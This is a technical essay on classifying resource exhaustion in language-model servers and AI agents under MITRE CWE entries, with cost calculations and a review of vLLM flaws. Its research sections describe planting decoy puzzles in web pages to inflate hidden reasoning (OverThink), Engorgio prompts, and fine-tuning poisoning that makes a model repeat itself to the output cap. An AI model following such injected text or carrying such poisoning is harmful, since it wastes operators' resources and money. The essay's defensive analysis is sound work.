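MITRE's *CWE-405* covers products that let an attacker make them consume excessive resources without doing equivalent work or proving authorization. MITRE labels the entry "allowed with review" and classes it as a resultant weakness, meaning it typically follows from another weakness. Anyone considering this entry should therefore look for the operation that multiplies the work.

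Suppose the spreadsheet assistant prepares a prompt by adding one token at a time to a list. A careless program copies the whole list at each step, so it copies one token, then two, then three, for a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2 after *n* tokens. A better program appends each token to the existing list, which takes about *n* steps. The last column assumes that the server copies 100 million tokens a second.

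| Tokens in the prompt | Steps when adding to the end | Tokens copied when rebuilding the list | Time for rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,500 | 0.005 seconds |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,005,000 | 0.5 seconds |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 5,000,050,000 | 50 seconds |

A prompt that is 100 times as long takes about 10,000 times as long to prepare, so developers who test only short prompts will not notice the problem. A limit of 10,000 tokens would keep the delay to half a second, but customers with long documents could not use the service for them. Changing how the program builds the list fixes the problem for everyone, so CWE-407, on inefficient algorithms, describes the mistake better than CWE-770.

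Growth can be much worse with a regular expression, a pattern that a program uses to search text. MITRE's example is `^(\w+\s?)*$`, which should recognize a sentence made only of words and spaces. The part `\w+` matches one or more letters, and the outer `*` lets the group in parentheses repeat. A ten-letter word can therefore be divided in 512 ways, from one group of ten letters to ten groups of one. If the text ends in a forbidden character, a typical search program tries all of them before reporting no match.

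Each extra letter doubles the number of possibilities. A 30-letter word has about 537 million, which would take over five seconds to search at 100 million a second. A 40-letter word would take about an hour and a half. A limit of 100 characters would therefore be almost useless here, though it would make the list-building program harmless. MITRE's repair changes the pattern so that it matches each word whole and cannot go back to divide it. CWE-1333, a narrower entry than CWE-407, covers this kind of mistake.

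Other entries under CWE-405 are relevant to uploaded files. CWE-409 covers highly compressed data, such as a small archive that unpacks into an enormous file. CWE-776 covers XML documents that define a piece of text by repeating another piece. In MITRE's example, 32 doublings turn one letter into four gigabytes. CWE-408 applies when a product does resource-intensive work too early, such as when a server unpacks an image before checking the caller's access key. Strangers can then use the server's processors, even if it refuses their requests afterwards.

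Some disproportionate work comes from the model's design rather than a mistake in the serving code. In most current language models, part of the computation compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work in that part grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. The developers of the serving software didn't choose that design and usually can't replace it without changing the model, but they can limit how many long prompts a caller may submit at once. If they set no limit, CWE-770 is a better match than CWE-407.

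### Published flaws in serving software

The table uses these questions to classify several published flaws in vLLM, the open-source serving program, and a 2022 flaw in Apache MXNet, a machine learning library. The last column gives the CWE entry that best matches the faulty operation, which may differ from the one in the CVE record.

| Flaw | Input | How the cost grows | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
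| vLLM, CVE-2025-48956 | An oversized HTTP header | With the size of the header | CWE-770 |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-29770 | Requests that add grammars to a cache on disk | With the number of different grammars | CWE-770 |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-46560 | Placeholders that the server expands | With the square of the input's length | CWE-407 |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-48887 | Text that the tool parser searches | According to the pattern, at worst exponentially | CWE-1333 |
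| Apache MXNet, 2022 | A model file | According to the pattern | CWE-1333 |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-62426 | Arguments for the chat template | According to what the argument controls | Depends on the patch |

An HTTP header is the part of a web request that comes before its content. Developers may limit the content but forget to limit the header, which the server has to read before it can do much else. The missing limit would still be a flaw if a stub replaced the model.

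CWE-770 fits the grammar cache because the cache has no maximum size. The server derives a set of rules, called a grammar, from each response schema and saves it to disk to avoid repeating that work. If each grammar takes up two megabytes, an attacker who sends 50,000 requests with different schemas can fill 100 gigabytes. The old files left on the disk can suggest CWE-772, but a cache is supposed to keep its files.

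Placeholders mark where an image or sound recording belongs in a prompt. Before the model runs, the server replaces each one with as many tokens as the image or recording needs. In CVE-2025-46560, the running time of this replacement step grows in the same way as in the list-building example. CWE-1333 fits only if a regular expression causes the slowdown, though mappers may consider it because the fault involves processing text.

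The tool parser reads the model's reply, so the attacker has to get the model to write the text that causes the delay. That may make an attack less reliable, but it doesn't change the CWE mapping, because a stub that returned the same text in place of the model would cause the same delay. Developers can fix the problem by rewriting the pattern or stopping the search after a set time. Rewriting is the more complete fix because a search with a time limit can still waste processor time on every attempt.

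In the MXNet case, the slow regular expression runs while the library loads a model. GCVE lists this flaw under CWE-400, although the entry's description identifies a regular expression as the cause. The attacker is whoever supplies the model file, and the damage may occur before the server accepts any requests. Limits on API requests would not prevent it.

The chat-template flaw is the hardest to classify from a short description. An argument the caller passes to the template could make it repeat a section too many times (CWE-834) or produce an enormous prompt (CWE-770). It could also make the server do a reasonable amount of work in the wrong place.

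CWE-1322, on blocking code in a single-threaded program, covers that last possibility. Many Python servers receive every request on one thread, or sequence of instructions, which switches to another request when the current one has to wait. A long calculation never waits, so if it runs on that thread, nobody else gets an answer until it finishes. The 50-second delay in the list-building example would then affect every caller instead of one. If the developers fixed the problem only by moving the work to another thread, CWE-1322 is the best match. If they restricted the argument, the choice of entry depends on what an unrestricted value could do.

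### Resource exhaustion in the AI view

In CWE version 4.20, MITRE described CWE-400 as "often prevalent" in AI and machine learning, but included no entry on resource consumption in the AI view it published with that release. The remark is also of limited use to mappers, because they should avoid mapping to CWE-400. They will often need CWE-770 instead, and MITRE does not list AI among the technologies on that entry's page.

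Version 5.0 probably did not resolve this inconsistency. The comparison of the two versions lists no relationship changes for CWE-405, 407, 674, 770, 771, 772, 789 or 834. Since a changed link is listed under both entries it connects, none of these entries can have joined the view's group of general weaknesses.

The relationship changes in CWE-400, 409, 410 and 1333 probably come from a view that MITRE introduced in version 5.0 for weaknesses covered by a secure coding guide for Python. Adding the four entries to that view would also explain why MITRE changed their references, platforms and links to outside classification schemes. The group has relationship changes too, so one of the four could have joined it, but that is less likely.

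MITRE expects to update the AI group often, so the gap may close. Until then, a team that uses the group as a checklist for reviewing a language model server should add CWE-770, 772, 407, 674 and 1333. Otherwise the review could miss the kinds of mistakes behind most of the vLLM flaws in the table.

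## Mapping exhaustion caused by long model output

The work needed to answer a request depends on the length of the output, which is unknown in advance because the decoding loop usually runs until the model produces a stop token. A server can therefore check every field of a request without being able to predict this work. A valid ten-word question may lead to a reply of 20 tokens or of 30,000.

When long replies exhaust a server, the mistake may be a missing limit, a faulty loop or a bad setting. Sometimes the model stops late and the developers made no mistake that CWE describes.

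### Stop probability and expected length

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the stop token. Suppose that every token has the same probability *p* of being the stop token, and that the output cap is *N* tokens. The loop always produces a first token. It produces a second only if the first was not the stop token, which has probability 1 − *p*. It produces a third with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on. Adding these probabilities for all *N* possible tokens gives the expected length:

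`expected length = (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p`

The table applies the formula to two caps.

| Stop probability per token | Expected length with a cap of 32,000 | Replies that run to 32,000 without a stop token | Expected length with a cap of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 500 | Almost none | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,600 | 4% | 3,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 27,400 | 73% | 3,900 |

With a stop probability of 1 in 500, the average reply length is the same under both caps, so a developer who tests only ordinary prompts has no reason to think the higher cap is risky. At 1 in 100,000, the cap largely determines reply length, and the average reply is seven times as long under the higher cap.

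A constant *p* is a simplification, because a real model computes a new stop probability after every token. This probability is usually tiny in the middle of a sentence and may be close to 1 after a complete answer. Once a model has written the same line several times, it can become more likely to repeat the line than to stop. Developers should therefore measure the lengths of real replies instead of estimating them from the formula.

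### Memory for a long reply

Long replies also take up memory. For each token, the server stores lists of numbers called keys and values, which the model needs when it computes later tokens. This store is the KV cache, and it holds most of the intermediate results that a server keeps for a request. In a common design, its size follows from the structure of the model:

`bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value`

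The factor of 2 accounts for the server storing both a key and a value. Layers are the successive stages of the model's computation, key-value heads are parallel parts of a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. A model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2-byte values needs 131,072 bytes (128 KiB) per token. A request that fills a context window of 131,072 tokens needs 16 GiB.

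On the same model, a 500-token reply adds about 63 MiB to the cache and a 32,000-token reply adds 3.9 GiB. A server with 64 GiB for its cache can hold about 1,000 of the short replies at once but only 16 of the long ones, before counting the prompts.

The long replies also occupy memory for longer. At 50 tokens a second, the short reply takes ten seconds and the long one almost eleven minutes. Memory and time both grow with length, so their product is roughly 4,000 times as large for a reply 64 times as long. When the cache is full, new requests must wait, or the scheduler must discard some stored results and compute them again later.

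If the server frees the cache when the reply ends, the high memory use is not a leak and CWE-772 does not apply, however long the reply was.

### Early attacks on running time

Before chatbots became common, researchers were already studying inputs that waste computation. In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov and colleagues searched for inputs that maximize a neural network's energy use or delay, and increased the energy consumption of image and language models by a factor of 10 to 200. As a defence, they proposed planning for the worst case instead of the average, so that a system stops a computation that exceeds a set amount of energy, just as an output cap stops a response that exceeds a set length.

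Dong and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to the stop token in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*. They tested 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Their prompts made replies roughly 2 to 13 times as long as normal, often reaching more than 90% of the output limit. The main tests assumed that the attacker had the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models.

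An attacker may also be able to cause long output by changing the model. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models*, studied fine-tuning, in which a customer trains an existing model further on chosen examples. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on data that included one harmful example, for less than a dollar. The resulting model repeated itself up to the 16,000-token limit, compared with an output of about 500 tokens before the attack. This attack works only if someone can add training data, so checks on incoming requests would not address its source.

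Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) point out in *OverThink* that these attacks have a practical weakness because a user can see that the output is strange and report it.

### Attacks that inflate hidden reasoning

Reasoning models make long output harder to notice. Before answering, they generate intermediate reasoning text, which many providers do not show users in full. The provider still has to compute this text and usually charges for it, so two identical answers can have very different costs.

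Kumar and colleagues studied applications that give a reasoning model text from outside sources, such as web pages or code repositories. An attacker puts an unrelated problem in one of these sources. The model works on it, then answers the user's question correctly. The attacker never has to send a request to the application, because ordinary users trigger the extra work when their questions lead the application to the altered source.

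One comparison tested attacks on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, using factual questions from FreshQA. The attack raised the average number of reasoning tokens from about 920 to about 13,500, and all the answers stayed correct. Two rival attacks raised the number by less than a factor of two and reduced accuracy to 80%.

Larger tests on nine models used 100 questions from FreshQA, 100 from the reading comprehension set SQuAD, and 150 from MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about a long story. The reported increases were 13 times for FreshQA, 46 times for SQuAD and 12 times for MuSR. Altered images had much less effect, at most 2.7 times.

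These ratios can be large even when the absolute increase is modest, if the question is easy and normally takes few reasoning tokens. Kumar and colleagues report the largest increase for coding agents as 17 times in one place and 12.7 times in another. The coding tests used 90 altered samples that the researchers made themselves, and the factual tests left out questions whose answers change often. The results are good evidence that the effect exists and can be large, but they do not show how often it happens in real services.

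The models they tested, including o1, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7, are no longer the newest, but the problem has not necessarily become smaller. Kumar and colleagues found that newer generations used up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens, and prices have risen too. They list GPT-5.5 Pro at $270 per million output tokens, compared with $1.50 for GPT-3.5 in 2023. At GPT-5.5 Pro's price, 920 tokens cost about 25 cents and 13,500 cost about $3.65. A company that offers free access or a flat subscription has to pay the difference itself.

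A problem's difficulty for people poorly predicts how many reasoning tokens a model will use on it. Across three models, Sudoku puzzles took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. The researchers suspect that problems with many small, checkable steps lead a model to repeatedly verify its work and backtrack. A filter that looks for advanced mathematics would therefore miss some of the text that causes the longest reasoning.

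Kumar and colleagues tested defences that included filtering and paraphrasing the outside text, and judged existing defences to be largely ineffective or harmful to the model's performance. A filter can catch a generic problem that an attacker has pasted into many pages. But if the attacker has written the problem around facts the user needs, removing it may also remove those facts.

*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines robots that use a model to interpret camera images, including written text. Text in a scene reliably slowed the model only when it made the task appear to need more reasoning. Signs of a long reply often appeared within the first 32 output tokens, so the researchers could estimate an attack's effect without waiting for the whole reply.

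A server could use the same signs for defence, for example by moving requests that seem likely to need a lot of computation into a separate queue. But the signs include words such as "analysis" and "pseudocode", which also occur in replies to legitimate hard questions. Users who ask those questions would wait longer but still get an answer.

### Long output without an attacker

Models also produce excessive output even without an attacker. *Inducing Overthink* (2026), which presents a denial-of-service attack on reasoning models, reviews several studies of this problem. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that models similar to o1 generate disproportionately long reasoning. Fan and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models tend to get caught in redundant loops when a question lacks an essential premise, instead of declining to answer.

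The second finding matters for ordinary products because users often leave out information. Someone might ask the spreadsheet assistant to convert a total into euros without saying which currency the price list uses. A good reply would ask for the currency, but a model might instead work through one possible currency after another. The request is valid, and no field check would reject it.

Sampling settings can also contribute to long output. In its usage notes for the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition or incoherent output. At a temperature of zero, the decoding loop always picks the most likely token, so if repeating a line is the most likely continuation, there is no random variation to interrupt the repetition.

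A server without an output cap has the same weakness whether a hostile web page, an incomplete question or a repetitive model causes a long reply.

### Six causes of the same outage

Suppose the spreadsheet assistant's server runs out of cache memory after several replies reach tens of thousands of tokens. The following cases produce similar logs but need different repairs.

| What the investigation finds | Repair | Best entry |
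|---|---|---|
| The server has no output cap | Add a cap | CWE-770 |
| Callers set the cap, and the server accepts any number | Check the number | CWE-606 |
| The code does not recognize the model's stop token, and nothing else ends the loop | Correct the stop condition and add a cap | CWE-835 |
| A changed temperature makes many replies repetitive | Restore a tested setting | CWE-1434 |
| A web page contains an unrelated puzzle, and the model spends its whole budget on it | Reduce the model's exposure to such text | CWE-1427, with a note that the repair is partial |
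| The limits work, and a difficult question needs a long answer | None, or more capacity | None, or CWE-410 |

CWE-834 and CWE-405 both describe parts of this outage, but neither is the best choice in any row.

### The missing limit

CWE-770, which covers allocation without limits, fits a server that lets a reply grow until memory runs out. The allocated resource is the cache memory or the request slot. In its detection advice, MITRE notes that automated analysis of configuration files may find settings that specify no maximum. A missing output cap is therefore fairly easy to find, but automated analysis cannot determine whether a cap of 32,000 tokens is too high for a particular server.

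The context window already limits every reply, but it reflects how much text the model can handle, not how much one customer should be able to use. In the earlier example, a single request can take up 16 GiB within that limit. Unless the operator planned for requests of that size, the lack of a separate cap is still a good match for CWE-770.

The case for CWE-770 is weaker when a cap exists and works. CWE-770 concerns missing "intended restrictions", so a mapper has to find out what the operator intended. If the operator deliberately chose a cap of 32,000 tokens, a reply of 31,000 tokens is within the restriction. If the documented cap is 4,000 tokens but the server applies it only to the visible answer, the hidden reasoning has no limit and CWE-770 fits well.

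A server that caps the length of each reply still needs limits for each customer. Customer limits are less effective against the attack Kumar and colleagues describe, because its requests come from many ordinary users. A limit on the total memory for long replies would still protect other requests, although some innocent users would have to wait.

MITRE advises developers to specify what should happen when an allocation reaches its limit. This matters for reasoning models because hidden reasoning tokens often count towards the output cap. According to Kumar and colleagues, users may pay for incomplete or empty responses. A server could avoid this by limiting reasoning to 24,000 tokens and reserving 8,000 for the answer. Without such a reserve, a cap may keep the server running but leave many replies useless.

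### Excessive iteration

The wording of CWE-834, which covers loops without a sufficient limit, closely fits the decoding loop. MITRE's *CWE-834* explains that a loop can cause harm without being infinite, because the effect depends on the resources each iteration consumes. A loop that counts to 32,000 takes a few milliseconds at most, but a decoding loop of the same length runs a large model 32,000 times and stores another 128 KiB each time.

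The entry therefore reflects that the repeated work itself uses a lot of resources, which CWE-770 does not mention. It also applies when processor time runs out before memory does.

The main obstacle to using CWE-834 is that, as of version 4.17, MITRE discouraged it because it is only one level below a pillar. MITRE told mappers to look at its children instead, which are CWE-674 for recursion, CWE-835 for loops that cannot end and CWE-1322 for blocking code. None of them describes a decoding loop that can end but often ends late. MITRE's notes on CWE-400 nevertheless suggest CWE-834, so a mapper who follows them may go from one discouraged entry to another.

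The mapper can use CWE-606 when the caller controls the limit. MITRE lists it as a weakness that can lead to excessive iteration (CWE-834). In other cases, CWE-770 is usually better, and the mapper can mention the excessive iteration in the description.

### A loop that cannot end

When a model repeats the same sentence for 32,000 tokens and then reaches the output cap, a user may report that it "looped forever", but CWE-835 does not apply. MITRE's *CWE-835* defines the weakness as an iteration or loop "with an exit condition that cannot be reached". The decoding loop normally ends at a stop token, the output cap or a full context window, and in this case it ended at the cap, as designed.

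If a model had the same nonzero probability of stopping at each token, an endless reply would be practically impossible even without a cap on length. With a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of continuing past one million tokens is about 1 in 22,000. The reply could still be long enough to cause an outage, but the loop generating it would have a reachable exit.

One of MITRE's examples supports a wider reading. A program keeps trying to connect to a server until it succeeds, so it never stops if the server does not respond. The loop could end in principle, but its exit depends on something outside the program. MITRE fixes this with a counter that limits the number of attempts. By analogy, an uncapped loop that waits for a model's stop token also depends on a component that the surrounding code does not control, and an output cap serves the same purpose as the counter.

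This analogy is strongest when nothing else can end the loop. Some serving programs drop the oldest tokens when the context window fills and then continue. If such a program has no output cap, filling the window doesn't stop generation. At a temperature of zero, the same retained text should always lead to the same next token, so once the entire retained text recurs, the program is in a cycle that will never produce a stop token, which CWE-835 describes well.

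Other clear cases of CWE-835 need no unusual behaviour from the model. The code may check for the wrong stop token after an operator installs a new model. The rules that the server derives from a response schema may always require another item, so the decoding loop can never choose a stop token. If the rules merely permit unlimited spaces between items, CWE-835 would be too strong, because a model might produce spaces for a long time but could also finish the structure.

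Two stubs can distinguish these possibilities. The first returns a stop token immediately, and if the loop continues, the code is failing to recognize the token. The second never returns a stop token, and if the loop continues past both the intended cap and the end of the context window, the code lacks a working limit. The tester should set a time limit outside the server before running either test.

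### Amplification

CWE-405, on asymmetric resource consumption, fits attacks that lengthen a model's reasoning. An attacker alters one web page and, with no further work, may cause every application that reads it to generate thousands of extra tokens.

MITRE gives a similar example from cryptography, in which a client sends a small, prepared message that makes the server carry out a computationally intensive calculation to set up a secure connection. One mitigation MITRE suggests is to disable the intensive algorithms, although it acknowledges that business requirements may prevent this. The operator of a reasoning model has the same difficulty, because turning off reasoning would remove the intensive step, but customers may have chosen the product for its reasoning.

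The entry fits less well when nobody is attacking, because its definition as of version 4.20 assumed an adversary. A user with no hostile aim can get the same reply by asking an incomplete question about currencies. The consumption is also less one-sided if the user pays for every token.

CWE-405 does not identify a repair either. MITRE recommends metering resource use and giving clients resources in line with their access level. Both measures are useful, but if they are missing, CWE-770 describes the missing limit more directly. CWE-407, the more specific entry for inefficient algorithms, is usually wrong here because the excess comes from the number of decoding steps, and the serving code may perform each step efficiently.

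### Inference parameters

*CWE-1434* is the only entry in MITRE's AI-specific group that concerns decoding settings. It covers products whose inference parameters, such as temperature, Top P and Top K, lead a generative model to produce "an unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs". Top P and Top K limit the next token to the more likely candidates.

The entry fits if an unsuitable temperature makes a model repeat itself, because the output is wrong, the setting causes it, and a better setting makes repetition less frequent. The high bill or full cache is then an impact of the repetitive output.

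A high output cap that allows correct but resource-intensive answers may fall outside the entry, because the answers are not erroneous and a long answer to a difficult question is not necessarily unexpected. The consequences that MITRE lists concern inaccurate output and errors that spread to other components, not exhaustion or loss of availability.

MITRE's main example supports the same conclusion. It configures a coding assistant with a context window of 8,192 tokens, an output cap of 4,096 tokens and a temperature of 1.5. Of these settings, MITRE criticizes only the temperature, which makes the model more likely to recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker could then publish a harmful package under one of those names.

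The phrase "unexpected outputs" in CWE-1434 could include unexpectedly long ones. This reading is more plausible if the operator has measured normal output lengths and a change of settings greatly increases them. Without such a measurement, almost any reply that uses a lot of resources would count as a weakness. CWE-1434 may fit an output cap that is too low better than one that is too high, because a low cap can cut off answers and make them wrong.

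The entry refers to a rate, which suits a model because its output varies. MITRE suggests changing the parameters and comparing the results, though it rates this method only moderately effective. For example, a tester could send the same 1,000 ordinary prompts at the recommended and deployed settings and count the replies that reach the cap. If 1 reply reaches it at the recommended setting and 50 do at the deployed setting, the deployed setting is a likely cause. If none do at either setting, a failure rate of up to about 0.3% is still plausible at each.

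Lowering the temperature to fix one problem can cause another. MITRE's example lowers it from 1.5 to 0.2 to reduce false package names, but DeepSeek warns that settings outside its recommended range can cause endless repetition. MITRE notes that nobody can determine the best temperature in advance. A team that changes it should test reply lengths as well as accuracy.

Published records are little help in borderline cases. As of CWE version 4.18, MITRE knew of no clear examples of CWE-1434 in the CVE list, and it suggests that reports may focus on the impact instead of the settings. Outsiders may also be unable to see the settings, so a record that mentions only long replies is not enough evidence for CWE-1434.

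### Whether long reasoning is a fault

Reasoning models deliberately use extra computation, which can improve an answer because the model may find an error and return to an earlier step. If a customer asks for a difficult proof, receives a correct one after 30,000 tokens and pays for them, the product has worked and there is no developer mistake for a CWE entry to describe.

The same 30,000-token proof can still reveal a mistake in the serving software, however good the proof is. If generating it prevents everyone else from using the service, the operator may have failed to limit one customer's share, which is a reason to consider CWE-770, or provided too few slots for expected demand, which is a reason to consider CWE-410. In either case, the weakness is in how the operator manages capacity, not in the length of the proof.

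Wasted reasoning is harder to judge because a server cannot determine beforehand which steps will help. A mapper can use the comparison from Kumar and colleagues, who give the model the same question with and without the added material, then compare the reasoning length and the answers. A tester should run both versions several times. If removing a passage reduces the average reasoning length from 13,500 tokens to 920 and the answers are equally good, the passage caused unnecessary work.

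Such a result establishes waste, but the mapper still needs to find what the developers could have done differently. They may have omitted a reasoning budget or let the application read pages it did not need. If they set sensible limits and the application had to read the page, the remaining problem is how the model responds to an instruction in outside text. CWE-1427 is the closest entry for that problem.

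The mapping can depend on whether the system has a deadline. A chatbot user may accept a correct reply after five minutes, but a robot that needs to avoid an obstacle may not be able to use a reply that late. The robot's developers should set a time limit and provide a safe action for when the model misses it. If they omit either, that omission would be their mistake, even if the model's reasoning was correct.

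Some cases leave no such decision to map. Suppose a model loops on 1 in 5,000 ordinary questions at its recommended settings, the server stops each reply at a reasonable cap, and other users notice nothing. MITRE views weaknesses broadly enough that a learned tendency to stop late could in principle be one, but none of the four entries in the AI-specific group describes it. A mapper should check the 16 weaknesses new in version 5.0 and, if none fits, record the model version, the settings and the measured rate without assigning a CWE number.

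## Mapping repeated agent calls and runaway costs

A system can use up its budget even if every reply is short. An agent calls the model again after each step until something ends the run, so a limit on each call does not limit the total.

Suppose the spreadsheet assistant's developers turn it into an agent that checks invoices against price lists. The server caps each reply at 4,000 tokens and each customer at 60 requests a minute. The agent makes one request every ten seconds and stays well within both limits. But nothing limits the number of steps in a run, so if the agent gets stuck on Friday evening, it can still be running on Monday morning.

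### How the cost grows

Applications usually resend the whole conversation at each step, because the model needs the earlier tool results to choose the next action. If the starting context is *c* tokens and each step adds *d* tokens, the first call sends *c* tokens, the second sends *c* + *d*, and the *n*th sends *c* + (*n* − 1)*d*. Adding these up gives the total for *n* steps:

`total input = n × c + d × n(n − 1) / 2`

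The table uses a starting context of 10,000 tokens that grows by 2,000 tokens per step, and a price of $4 per million input tokens. The last column assumes the provider charges a tenth of that price for text it has already processed.

| Steps | Input in the last call | Total input | Cost | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28,000 | 190,000 | $0.76 | $0.18 |
| 100 | 208,000 | 10.9 million | $44 | $5 |
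| 200 | 408,000 | 41.8 million | $167 | $18 |

Going from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the cost, because the second term of the formula grows with the square of the number of steps. A developer who tests only ten-step tasks pays less than a dollar for each and has little reason to expect a bill of $167. The model's output adds only $2 over 200 steps if it writes 500 tokens per step at $20 per million tokens.

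The discount in the last column comes from prompt caching. The provider keeps the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later call starts with exactly the same text. An agent that only appends to its context benefits greatly, but the cost still grows with the square of the number of steps.

The discount is also easy to lose. If the prompt includes the current time near its start, the text changes at every step, and the provider has to process everything after that point again. Providers also delete cached results after a period without use, often a few minutes. If an agent waits half an hour between attempts, each attempt may therefore cost the full price.

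Dropping or summarizing old steps also saves money. If the application keeps the context at 100,000 tokens, each further step costs about 40 cents without caching. The total cost still grows in proportion to the number of steps. At one step every ten seconds, a loop costs $144 an hour, or $8,640 over a 60-hour weekend.

Backlund and Petersson (2025) used both kinds of limit in *Vending-Bench*, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. They limited most runs to 2,000 messages and a context of 30,000 tokens, and a run still used more than 20 million tokens. Without the context limit, resending the full history with every message would have used about a billion tokens, assuming each message added 500. Every model they tested failed in some runs, and the failures included loops from which the models rarely recovered. Those models date from early 2025, so the results are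 weak evidence of how often current models get stuck.

### How agent loops fail to end

The simplest failure is repeating a call that cannot succeed. For example, an agent requests column F of a price list with only five columns, receives an error, and requests column F again. Repeating a call makes sense after a temporary network fault but not after a permanent error. Tool developers can help by stating in the error message that the column does not exist, and the framework can stop a run after several identical calls.

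Waiting longer after each failure also limits the damage. MITRE mentions increasing delays as a way to slow down an attacker, and they slow down a stuck agent too. If the first delay is one second and each later delay is twice as long, the agent makes 16 retries in the first day, compared with 8,640 at a fixed delay of ten seconds.

Besides wasting tokens, repeated calls can duplicate actions. For example, an agent may pay twice if the first payment succeeds but its confirmation gets lost. CWE-837, which covers failure to enforce that an action happens only once, describes that mistake better than any entry on resource consumption. A step cap would reduce the number of duplicate payments, but the payment tool should reject even the first duplicate.

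Two agents can also trigger each other repeatedly. The invoice agent emails a supplier to confirm a price, and the supplier's agent replies with thanks and an offer of further help. The invoice agent answers politely, and the exchange continues. Each program handles one message and finishes normally, so a programmer who reads only one of them may find no loop.

In other cases the agent cannot recognize that it has met its goal. For example, someone tells it to continue until its total matches the invoice, but the invoice rounds each line and the agent rounds only the sum, which leaves a difference of one cent. MITRE's examples for CWE-834 include a similar fault in a web browser, which crashed because its code relied on imprecise decimal arithmetic to exit a loop.

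*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in more than 1,600 records of runs by systems with several agents. Repeating steps made up about 16% of the failures, and failing to recognize when to stop made up about 12%. These percentages are approximate because a language model did most of the classification. They also don't measure cost, since an agent may repeat a step twice and then recover.

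Finally, a tool's output can keep adding work. For example, a search returns ten documents that each mention others, and the agent adds them all to its task list. If every task creates two more, the tenth round after the first task has 1,024 tasks. Work can also multiply when agents start other agents, which can get around a step limit. With a limit of 50 steps per agent, a main agent that starts a new agent at every step can cause 2,500 further steps, even if the new agents start none of their own.

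An attacker may supply the text that adds work, as with the puzzles that Kumar and colleagues hid in web pages. CWE-1427 may then describe how the work got onto the list, but the list still needs a limit.

### Comparing CWE-770, CWE-799 and CWE-834

MITRE's *CWE-799* covers products that do not properly limit "the number or frequency of interactions" with an actor, which can be a person or an automated process. It is a class labeled "allowed with review", so a mapper should first look at its two children, CWE-307 (repeated login attempts) and CWE-837. Neither describes an agent that makes too many model calls, so CWE-799 remains a reasonable candidate.

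MITRE reworded the description of CWE-799 in version 5.0 but did not change its mapping notes or add it to the AI view.

In a runaway run, CWE-770 concerns the resources the product allocates, CWE-799 concerns the product's interactions with another actor, and CWE-834 concerns the loop.

| Failure | Best entry | Why the others fit less well | Who could most easily set the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
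| The agent repeats a failed call | CWE-770, if the run has no limit | CWE-834 describes the loop but is discouraged | Framework author |
| Two agents answer each other | CWE-799 | For CWE-834, neither program may contain a loop | Either application developer |
| The agent cannot recognize that it has met its goal | CWE-770, or CWE-835 if ordinary code tests for an impossible result and nothing else ends the run | For CWE-799, there may be no other actor | Application developer |
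| Tool output keeps adding work | CWE-770 | CWE-834 does not identify the unlimited task list | Application developer |

MITRE still discouraged mapping to CWE-834 in an edition later than 4.17, and the entry's mapping notes did not change in version 5.0. CWE-834 would otherwise be a tempting choice for three of the four rows.

MITRE's examples support using CWE-770 for growing lists of work. In one, a program starts a new process for every connection without counting how many are running, much like an agent that starts another agent for every task. In another, an attacker sends many directives, and the product opens a separate window for each.

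CWE-799 fits best when the other party can keep the exchange going. In one of MITRE's examples, which is close to the repeated tool call, a program reads a username and password from a connection and tries again until the login succeeds. MITRE's fix adds a counter and a maximum number of attempts. However, an outsider supplies each login attempt, whereas an agent stuck on column F generates its own calls. If the tool belongs to another company, that company may also have a CWE-799 weakness for accepting so many requests.

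### Who could have set the bound

A vulnerability belongs to a particular product, so the mapper has to decide which product lacked the limit. Framework authors are in the best position to count steps because their code runs the loop. LangChain's AgentExecutor, for example, has a default limit of 15 steps. If an application developer turns off such a limit without replacing it, the weakness is in the application. If the framework ignores a limit the developer set, or starts a new count for every additional agent, the weakness is in the framework.

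Framework authors can't know how many steps a particular task needs. Checking one invoice may take eight steps and checking a year's invoices may take 3,000, so the application developer has to choose the step limit. The operator pays the bill and knows how much a customer's work is worth, so the operator should be able to set a budget. This fits MITRE's advice to let the system administrator define each user's limits. CWE-770 fits a product that gives the operator no way to set a budget better than it fits one whose operator left a clearly documented setting blank.

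To test for a missing bound, a developer can replace the model with a stub that always requests another tool call. If the limit works, the run will still end. Automated code analysis is less likely to find the problem. MITRE warns that such analysis is unsuitable for custom resources, such as bulletin board posts when a rule allows each user only a few a day. A daily budget for model calls is the same kind of rule. Manual reviewers may also miss the problem because, according to MITRE, they may pay little attention to this weakness when they don't consider denial of service a significant risk.

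The developer also has to decide what happens when an agent reaches the limit. An agent that stops halfway through renaming 500 files can leave the folder in a worse state than before. MITRE advises that every failed allocation should leave the system in a safe state. Here, that could mean recording which files the agent has renamed so that someone can finish or undo the work.

### Cost without an outage

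A service that buys model calls from a large provider may never run out of capacity. When an agent gets stuck repeating calls, the service can still answer every customer on time, and the only sign of trouble is the bill. If a customer pays $20 a month and one stuck run costs the operator $167, the operator has lost more than eight months of that customer's payments. Security practitioners call an attack meant to run up the operator's bill "denial of wallet".

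MITRE lists crashes, slow service, lost access and the possible failure of security checks as consequences of CWE-400. For CWE-770, it lists only effects on availability. Neither list includes financial loss, but the lists describe typical consequences. The definitions don't require an outage, so a missing limit is the same mistake whether it exhausts memory or the operator's budget.

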